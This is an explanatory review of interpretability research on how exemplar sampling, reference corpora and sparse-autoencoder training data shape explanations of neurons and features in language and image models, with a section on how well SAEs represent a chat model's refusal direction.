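Researchers studying language models have usually chosen the inputs that activate a unit most strongly as exemplars. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page, recounts that Bills and colleagues got better explanations from highly activating text than from random text, so they used the top 20 of 50,000 inputs. But neurons rarely activate on random text, so the random examples would have contained little to explain. A fairer comparison would draw random examples from the inputs that activate the unit.

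Bills and colleagues' scores also mostly measure how well an explanation predicts strong activations. Out of 307,200 neurons, they reported just over 1,000 explanations with a score of at least 0.8. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Their own descriptions have a higher average, but it has the same limitation because most of their test excerpts were also highly activating.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran the fairer comparison in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), using more than 500 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They collected activations on 10 million tokens and showed a language model 40 excerpts per feature. These were either the most activating excerpts, a random selection of activating ones, or equal numbers from each decile of the feature's activations.

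They tested each explanation on 100 new excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that don't. In the detection test, a language model used the explanation to judge whether each excerpt activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the right ones. The embedding test used a small model to measure how similar each excerpt is to the explanation. The median scores were:

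| Exemplars shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers per decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Using only the top exemplars lowers the fuzzing score by four points and the detection score by two, but gives the best embedding score. These differences are small compared with those between features. With top exemplars, the middle half of features have fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83. Random and decile sampling perform alike, as expected, since 40 random excerpts include about four from each decile.

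The averages don't show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on top exemplars tend to be too narrow. They are better for ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but they miss more of its weak activations.

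Two of their features show how much the choice of exemplars can change an explanation's score. The explanation of one feature, written from top exemplars, was the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When the exemplars came from the whole range, the explanation also included the words "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For the other feature, the top exemplars were clearly about food and leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89. With random exemplars, the language model wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance. A project could write both explanations for each feature and keep the one with the higher score.

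Testing can reveal the weakness of explanations based on a unit's strongest activations only if the test excerpts come from the whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues point out that they would have missed this weakness if they had tested only on the most activating excerpts.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Some newer methods give a neuron more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows any number of descriptions, including none, and evaluates how well they fit and how much the neuron's meanings differ. *NeuronScope*, which writes separate explanations, reports "significantly higher activation correlation" than methods that write an explanation in a single pass.

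Several descriptions of a unit may all cover the same range of activations. If all the exemplars of the snow unit came from its top activations, a method might separate skiing from snowmobiles but miss dogs. To cover other ranges, the exemplars would have to include weaker activations too, as they do in the work by La Rosa and colleagues.

A description can also fit a neuron's activations without identifying what the neuron does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the explanations that Bills and colleagues published. Even among the 0.6% of neurons with the best-rated explanations, precision was only 0.64, so about a third of the text that matched an explanation failed to activate the neuron. A second test used the explanations to choose neurons to intervene on. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect on the model's behavior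 as randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant concept worked far better.

Different exemplars might not solve this problem. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. They explain such features by increasing their activation and recording which next tokens become more likely.

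### The case for top activations

Top activations are easy to collect. Software can keep a running list of the 20 highest for each unit and discard the rest, whereas sampling from the whole range requires storing many more activations or running the model again. Top activations are also easier to understand. Oikarinen and Weng cite research showing that a unit's highest activations often make sense to people, but that activations further down the range quickly become difficult to understand. La Rosa and colleagues found unspecialized ranges, which suggests that the weakest activations often have no clear subject.

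Using only the strongest activations saves little money once the activations are stored. Explaining forty excerpts costs the same whichever part of the activation range they come from, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs $200. Scoring the explanations used to be a bigger obstacle. For 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each, they estimate that predicting every token's activation, as Bills and colleagues did, costs at least $3,600, while the detection test costs $588 with the same language model. Projects can therefore now afford to test explanations on the whole range.

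Explaining a unit using only its highest activations also creates a security risk. Oikarinen and Weng cite studies in which researchers manipulated such explanations.

The argument for top activations is stronger for sparse features than for neurons. Setting a feature to zero has no effect on a token where it is already zero, so all its impact comes from tokens where it is active. If Top Impact is computed over tokens instead of images, the 0.021% of tokens that activate Neuronpedia's "percentile" feature have a Top Impact of 100%. A gated neuron, by contrast, has at least a small effect on almost every token.

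The share of a feature's impact that the exemplars cover still depends on the feature's density. In a 3.1-million-token sample, the "percentile" feature has 660 active tokens, and twenty exemplars, counted as one token each, make up 3% of them. A feature with a density of 1.277% has about 40,000 active tokens, and twenty exemplars make up only 0.05%. If the simple model used for Top Impact also holds for active tokens, the exemplars account for about 14% of the "percentile" feature's impact but only 0.4% of the denser feature's. Top exemplars therefore summarize rare features much better than common ones.

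SAE features also get higher explanation scores than neurons. Paulo and colleagues compared the two, keeping only the 32 most active neurons on each token to make neuron activations sparser. The median fuzzing score in Gemma-2-9B was 0.76 for features from the larger SAE and 0.62 for neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.81 for features and 0.55 for neurons, not far above chance. When they kept 256 neurons per token, the neurons' scores fell slightly in both models.

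These scores show that features are easier to explain than neurons, but they don't measure how much worse the explanations of each become when the examples come only from the strongest activations. In the sampling comparison, SAE features typically lost two to four points in detection and fuzzing, but Paulo and colleagues did not run that comparison on neurons. The clearest evidence that neurons change meaning between activation ranges comes from image models, so the size of the problem in language models remains uncertain.

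## Does a different dataset give a different explanation?

Exemplars from a unit's whole activation range still come from a single reference corpus, and the same unit can get a completely different explanation when researchers switch to another corpus. This has happened with neurons in a language model, neurons in an image model, and SAE features. The cause is less clear. A unit may respond to different things in different kinds of text, or the explanation may depend so heavily on a few exemplars that any new sample would change it.

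### Neuron 221

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns sentences into vectors that other software can use, rather than writing text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the last layer's vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron.

They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they then looked at the sentences with the highest activations in each corpus. They give examples from three of the corpora for neuron 221:

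| Corpus | Among the top sentences | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Wikipedia question answering | A football club's stadium plans in June 2006, an air battle in September 1940, a band's new contract in August 2010 | Historical events, or sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Characters take out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie | Someone producing an object |

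Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably have called this a song-title neuron.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for a shared property in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top ten sentences, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

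| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-ten sets are therefore at least partly real, although some annotators found patterns nearly three times as often as others. But annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

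The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have one. This average may come from very few neurons, because the breakdown by corpus lists only 5, 8, 6 and 6 sets for neurons. If that breakdown is complete, the annotators compared at most five neurons on all four corpora.

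### Regions, clusters and directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion geometrically. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of this space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. Similar sentences are close together within each region, so the points farthest along an axis in the Quora region are often a cluster of similar questions, while those farthest along it in the novels region are often a cluster of similar sentences about something else. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, but the northernmost towns in Brazil are not.

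One test compared the distances between a neuron's top sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbors in the whole corpus. If the pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. Their overlap averaged 0.026 for groups of top sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for groups without one. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 5% level in either of the two Wikipedia corpora separately.

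A few unusual sentences made up a large share of the top-ten lists. On Quora, the 1% of questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length left the top sentences mostly unchanged, so it wouldn't help either.

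The geometric account leads to a distinction between types of concept:

| Type of concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Global | Moving in one direction leads to more and more sentences about math, from any starting point |
| Dataset-level | The same is true, but only within the region that one corpus occupies |
| Local | Sentences about math form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily to more of them |

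A top-ten list can't distinguish between these types, since all of them can produce ten sentences about math. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also looked across the full activation range. For each corpus and neuron, they sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word or symbol rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this would happen in 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7%. Within a single corpus, it happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, so many directions have some meaning within a corpus.

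Only 1.9% of the combinations had a steady trend in all four corpora. If trends in different corpora were unrelated, the expected share would be about 0.5%, the product of the four corpora's rates. Some concepts therefore seem to be global, but more than 90% of the trends in any one corpus are missing from at least one of the others.

Merging the corpora might not reveal all of a neuron's meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in pairs of corpora and found that they overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top activation in one corpus was higher than every top activation in the other. A merged top ten would then come entirely from one corpus and would not show the pattern from the other. The same could happen in the mixture of chat and web text that Choi and colleagues used. Keeping a separate top ten for each part of the mixture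 would avoid this.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT findings by arguing that the illusion may not affect some neurons. It studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, which should have the same function in any context. The text excerpts that activate them most come from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile. This is reassuring for those two datasets, but a merged list can't show what the neuron's strongest activations in the remaining datasets look like. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

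The BERT study covers the last layer of one model and one token per sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at two earlier layers only informally, and believe the illusion occurs there too.

### Image neurons with two labels

A similar experiment on image models avoids human judgment in the labeling step. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 model that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labeled its neurons once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden, the collection that Zhou and colleagues used.

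For 123 neurons, the best label reached the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 with both datasets. These are five of them:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.08 | Potted plant | 0.19 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.07 | Airplane | 0.19 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.07 | Horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.04 | Bus | 0.28 |
| 384 | Washer | 0.04 | Bicycle | 0.20 |

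Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the other three as very different. They report very different labels for 60 of the 123 neurons (49%) in the main text, but 69 (56%) in the supplement. They don't explain the discrepancy, but deciding whether two labels are "very different" involves some judgment, and both figures are about half.

A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses, with only one of these concepts showing up in each dataset's explanation. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the IoU of both labels for each of the 69 neurons. Only 7 had an IoU above 0.04 for both, so the researchers concluded that neurons responding to multiple concepts don't explain the differences.

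That conclusion may be too strong, because a concept's IoU depends on how common the concept is. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If a dog fills 3% of each ADE20k image that contains one, dogs cover 0.015% of all pixels. Even if the neuron's top 0.5% of activations covered every dog pixel, the IoU would be only 0.015/0.5 = 0.03. A neuron that responds to dogs and something else would therefore fail the test on ADE20k no matter how reliably it responds to dogs.

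Changing the dataset also changes the activation threshold. Network Dissection calculates the threshold separately for each dataset, so a neuron's strongest activations on Pascal could be moderate compared with its activations on ADE20k. Labels from the two datasets may therefore describe different parts of the neuron's activation range. Using the same threshold for both datasets would separate this effect from the effect of their different labels.

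Ramaswamy and colleagues found that directions also depend on the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, they trained two simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's vectors, one with each dataset. The classifiers worked well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Like the dataset-level concepts in BERT, each direction works on its own dataset but has little in common with the direction from the other.

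They also measured how well each dataset represents the model's behavior by retraining the model's final layer on it to reproduce the original scene predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k but only 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the model's training images. Labels from ADE20k may therefore be a better guide to what the neurons do on the training images. All of these results come from one scene-recognition model.

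*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) also compares labels from two image datasets. It confirms labels for 32 neurons with one dataset and 19 with the other. But it uses a different network for each dataset, so the comparison can't show whether the same neuron would keep its label.

Part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal could come from which images each happens to contain. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) measures this kind of sampling noise. Yan et al. create 100 versions of one dataset by drawing images from it at random, with repeats allowed, and label each neuron on every version. If a neuron gets the label "horse" on 97 versions, the label is stable. If the labels vary more, they report a set of labels that together cover at least 95 versions.

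They also show that the error in a label's score typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For IoU, *n* is the number of images in which the neuron is highly active, the concept is present, or both. With a true IoU of 0.05 and 100 such images, the typical error is about √(0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.02, which is enough to change which label scores highest when several have similar scores. Some other measures do much worse with rare concepts. In simulations with a concept present in 1 of 1,000 images, recall (the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is highly active) was far less accurate than IoU.

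In tests on a ResNet-50 model, Yan and colleagues found that Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those from a newer method. This suggests, indirectly, that sampling noise isn't the main reason ADE20k and Pascal give different labels. But resampling a dataset can't show how a neuron responds to things the dataset doesn't contain. If a dataset has no horses, a neuron could be labeled "pool table" in all 100 of 100 resamples even if it also responds to horses.

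### SAE features on four corpora

The most recent experiment, by Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how well explanations predict activations. It used SAEs trained on the Pile for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The text for the experiment came from the Pile, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), Wikipedia and code on GitHub.

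For each feature and corpus, they showed a language model the ten excerpts with the highest activations and had it write an explanation. They then scored the explanation on the same corpus using detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity. Detection and fuzzing are similar to the tests by Paulo and colleagues, and simulation is similar to the correlation score that Choi and colleagues used. Purity measures whether the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly all match the explanation.

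If the scores reflect a stable property of the features, a feature that scores well on one corpus should also score well on another. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from corpus to corpus. An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. Two invented cases show why averages are not enough:

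| Feature | Score on first corpus | Second corpus, consistent case | Second corpus, inconsistent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average on the second corpus is 0.57 in both cases, but the simplest version of the ICC is 0.95 in the consistent case and −0.90 in the inconsistent one. The estimate can be negative when scores for the same feature vary more than the average scores of different features.

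The other measure compares the ten highest-scoring features on each corpus. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both top tens divided by the number in at least one. For two top tens drawn at random from *N* features, the index is about 10/(2N − 10). The *lift* is the actual index divided by this chance value. With 190 features, the chance value is 0.027. If two corpora share one top feature, the index is 1/19, or 0.053, and the lift is 1.9.

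The table shows the results for the change of corpus. The lifts are averages over all pairs of corpora.

| Score | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Top-ten lift, Pythia | Top-ten lift, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 4.34 | 9.22 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | 3.85 | 4.57 |

Every ICC is poor, but the average scores don't show this, as in the invented example. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora.

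Van der Ben and colleagues emphasize the overlap between the Pile and C4, because both consist of general web text. They report a top-ten lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models, which is below chance. In their detailed results, however, 0.68 is the average over all corpus pairs for simulation on Pythia, and the corresponding average for Apertus is 0.97. The confidence intervals are 0 to 2.63 and 0 to 2.01, so neither average is distinguishable from chance.

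A top-ten list is also a coarse measure. A single shared feature gives a lift of about 1.9, so an average lift of 0.68 over six pairs of corpora means that roughly two pairs shared one feature and the others shared none. For detection, the overlap was well above chance, with a lift of 9.22, or about four shared features out of ten.

The corpus also determined which features could be tested. In Pythia, 258 features were active on at least one excerpt from the Pile, but only 215 on Wikipedia and 190 on all four corpora. Only 143 were active on at least ten excerpts from the Pile. In Apertus, 264 features were active on at least one corpus, and requiring ten excerpts reduced that number by 51%, to 130. Many explanations in the study are therefore based on fewer than ten excerpts.

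A feature counted as active if its activation exceeded 0.1 on Pythia or 100 on Apertus. These cutoffs apply to raw values, so normalizing the activations could change which features the study included.

### Specialization or sampling noise?

Either specialized features or sampling noise could explain a low ICC across corpora. A specialized feature might have a clear meaning in encyclopedia articles and none in code. If the cause is sampling noise, a second sample from the same corpus would change the scores just as much.

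Van der Ben and colleagues tested the second possibility by drawing new examples from the Pile alone. They took the 100 excerpts that activate a feature most, chose ten of these at random, and had the language model write and score a new explanation. They did this five times for each feature.

| Score | Model | ICC with a new corpus | ICC with new examples from the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 0.03 | −0.02 |
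| Simulation | Apertus | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Detection | Pythia | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Detection | Apertus | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Purity | Pythia | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Purity | Apertus | 0.11 | −0.08 |

Drawing new examples from the same corpus disrupted simulation and purity scores at least as much as switching to a new corpus did. Specialization can't explain the disruption within a corpus, because the kind of text stayed the same. Differences between corpora also didn't grow as the corpora became less alike, although van der Ben and colleagues had expected them to. Rewording an explanation while keeping the same test excerpts had little effect on simulation scores (ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93), so most of the instability doesn't come from the wording.

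The comparison is flawed, though, because something other than chance must have affected all the features in a draw together, perhaps the way the test excerpts were assembled. On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each average covers more than 200 features, so independent random choices should change it by only about 0.02. Apertus has entirely different features, but its averages followed almost the same sequence, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13.

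The ICC for draws counts these shared shifts as noise within features, which lowers it. A shift that is equal for all features doesn't affect the top-ten lift, and for simulation the lift was also close to chance, at 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. Sampling noise is therefore probably substantial, but the ICCs may exaggerate it.

Scores can also vary widely when the explanation barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

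Different datasets can also give the same feature explanations that describe different concepts. One Apertus feature got explanations about assembly language on code and the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, both with simulation scores of 0.82. Another got explanations about titles on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. Van der Ben and colleagues see no obvious common concept in these four, yet their average similarity was 0.81 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. The average similarity between explanations from different corpora was 0.82 for all Apertus features. This high average doesn't by itself show that the explanations agree, because explanations with no obvious common concept can score almost the same.

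Some features look specialized, or at least broader than any one explanation suggests. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria on the Pile, diseases on C4 and Wikipedia, and computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores were between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four corpora. A feature for infection in general would produce these results, and no single corpus would have revealed it. Detection scores on Apertus also fit specialization better than noise, since they agreed more across corpora than across draws.

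The small size of the corpora limits what these results imply for larger projects. Each corpus had only 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A feature with a density of 0.007% would be active on about 22 of them, so its top ten excerpts would include nearly half of its activations. In 3 billion tokens it would be active 210,000 times, and the top ten would include only its very strongest activations. Explanations from a large corpus could be more consistent, because the strongest activations tend to be more specific. Or they could depend on a few odd documents, as in the Quora top tens.

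Splitting each corpus in half would better separate the two possibilities. Researchers could explain each unit once per half, then compare agreement between halves of one corpus with agreement between corpora. If explanations agree 90% of the time within a corpus but only 40% between corpora, the units respond differently to different text. If they agree 40% of the time in both comparisons, the method is unreliable and the choice of corpus hardly matters. The BERT study lacks this control, so the patterns it found could be stable within each corpus, or a second sample of Quora questions might have given neuron 221 a meaning unrelated to songs.

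A further check is to test each explanation on the other corpora. If "song titles" predicts neuron 221's activations on Quora but not in novels, the explanation is too narrow for general use, even if every new sample from Quora supports it.

Researchers can also look for activating text without relying on a corpus. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes putting every token in a model's vocabulary into short, fixed templates and recording which ones activate a feature. For one feature, most of the 45 examples on Neuronpedia highlighted the word "the". The scan found 22 other tokens that activate it. None of them appeared in those examples, though they may well occur in the underlying corpus. Together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggest that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages. However, short templates can't activate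 a feature that responds only to the subject of a long passage.

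## How does training data limit what a sparse autoencoder can show?

An SAE's features are fixed after training, so running more text through it can reveal more of what activates them but can't add new ones. A concept that was rare in the training text may have no feature of its own. In that case, changing the reference corpus or normalization formula can't make the concept show up as a highly active feature, because there is no activation to normalize.

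### Why rare concepts lose out

SAE training minimizes an average over all tokens. For the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the loss is

L = average over tokens of ( |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ|dᵢ| ),

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the vector x, fᵢ|dᵢ| is the size of feature i's contribution, and λ sets the penalty for activity. A feature can lower the loss only on tokens where it is active. If a concept occurs on a share *p* of tokens, and a dedicated feature would lower the loss by *r* on each of them, the average gain is p × r. The number of features is fixed, so concepts with small gains tend to go without one.

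In this invented example, the dictionary has room for one more feature:

| Concept | r | Share of web text | Gain on web text | Share of chat | Gain on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in news reports | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| End of a harmful request | 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

On web text, the feature for dates is worth 200 times as much as the one for harmful requests. On chat, it is worth a fifth as much. (Real training adjusts all features gradually instead of choosing them one by one, but a concept that seldom appears also seldom affects the adjustments.)

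A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. Suppose each fires on 1% of tokens, independently of the other. When both are at their median active strength, each has a percentile score of 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, where 3 means 1 in 1,000. The two fire together on 1 token in 10,000, but a list of highly active units wouldn't show how rare the combination is.

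Thresholds learned in training can also hide a concept that does have a suitable feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs in which each feature has its own learned threshold, and values below it are set to zero while values above it stay unchanged. If a feature's threshold is 3 and its values on chat never exceed 2.5, its activation is zero on every chat token, and dividing by a maximum or a quantile can't change that. Researchers could read the values before the cutoff, but the SAE wasn't trained to make those small values meaningful.

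### How rare is too rare?

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it and took the five features with the highest activations on the last token. Claude then wrote explanations of these features, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically indicated the concept.

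They repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name appears in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of *live* features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

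| Features | Live features | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

If the same rule holds for an SAE with 32,768 live features, a concept has to appear about once in 33,000 tokens.

The rule is approximate for several reasons. A feature that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so some features counted as dead may just be rare. The search ranked features by unnormalized activation, so it could have missed a borough's feature whose activations are generally small. Templeton and colleagues add that their SAE's training data closely resembled the model's. A missing feature could therefore mean that the model itself represents the concept weakly.

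Image experiments that change only the SAE's training data avoid this last ambiguity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests leaving out pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A single feature detects tench very accurately when the training data includes them. When it doesn't, features for other things can still detect tench, but the resulting representation may be incomplete. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a search for a feature that detects birds with purple underparts retrieved four images, none of which showed such a bird. The paper attributes this to how few of these birds are in the data.

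More training text in a language doesn't always give an SAE more features specific to that language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examines SAEs whose training text was 74% English, with German, French, Spanish and Italian making up the rest. These five languages had fewer features of their own than languages absent from the training text. This may be because the five share so much vocabulary that many of their features respond to several of them, and so don't count as specific to one.

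### The refusal direction

Harmful requests are rare in web text and much more common in chat logs, so they are a good test of whether training data matters. In a chat model, the refusal direction is the difference between the average activation vector just before the reply to harmful requests and the same average for harmless ones. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that compared how well SAEs trained on different text could reconstruct this direction.

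The experiment used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens, and both sets of text were in the model's chat format. Each SAE was about six percentage points better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile | Active features per token on chat |
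|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 |

The researchers then passed the vectors for harmful and harmless requests through each SAE and computed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The chat SAE's direction was considerably closer to the original, even though that SAE used fewer features per token.

The difference was larger when they allowed only a few features. They ranked features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless requests, then approximated the refusal direction with the best weighted sum of the top ones. One feature from the chat SAE did as well as about 32 from the Pile SAE.

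The features also differ. In the chat SAE, the top two fire on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the top feature often fires at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE has a feature for harmful subjects, which fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", but it is less specific to requests. Someone using the Pile SAE to look for a refusal would have to recognize a pattern across dozens of features, most with unhelpful descriptions.

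To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. An SAE trained on the chat model with only 100 million tokens of user requests also reconstructed it better than the Pile SAE did.

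These results come from one small model and a single SAE for each combination, so random starting weights could explain part of the difference. But SAEs trained on chat text did better on both the base model and the chat model, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

### From base models to chat models

Other evidence suggests that SAEs trained on base models transfer well to chat. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general training text for each. Switching to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat version of the model added another 2–3%. The loss relative to SAEs trained on chat models and chat text was mostly between 5% and 10%. The chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so this comparison may understate the base SAEs' shortfall.

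The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training text.

A sparse autoencoder can transfer well on average and still reconstruct refusals poorly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, and the unexplained variance on the one token before the reply rises from 20% to 80%. If all tokens count equally, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Averaging over tokens keeps rare concepts out of the dictionary, and it also means that the usual quality measures barely change when those concepts are missing.

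Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, it can use its features differently. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same text and selected the tokens whose vectors differed most, about 13% to 17% of them. The SAEs still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but with different features. The Jaccard index, which measures overlap, was between 0.1 and 0.5 for the features active in the two versions, so if each set had 100 features, only 18 to 67 would be the same.

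They call this *feature drift* and propose that chat training mostly changes the contexts in which existing features activate. If so, reference distributions measured on the base model can be wrong for the chat model, even on identical text, and feature descriptions written from the base model's activations may be wrong too.

Refusals show both drift and incomplete coverage. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features of the base SAE whose activations increased most on harmful requests, once in the Gemma-2-2B chat model and once in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. The best combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, leaving about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. The base SAE therefore has features related to refusals, but even 64 of them represent the refusal direction poorly.

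### Training on narrower text

A larger dictionary can cover more concepts, but some of the additional features only draw finer distinctions within concepts that the smaller dictionary already covered. In the SAEs from Templeton and colleagues, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the largest. The 4-million-feature SAE also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) also describes both features for new concepts and features for finer distinctions.

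*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on broad data uses its limited dictionary on common patterns. The paper trains SAEs on medical text instead, and reports that their features are more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope, an earlier general-purpose collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

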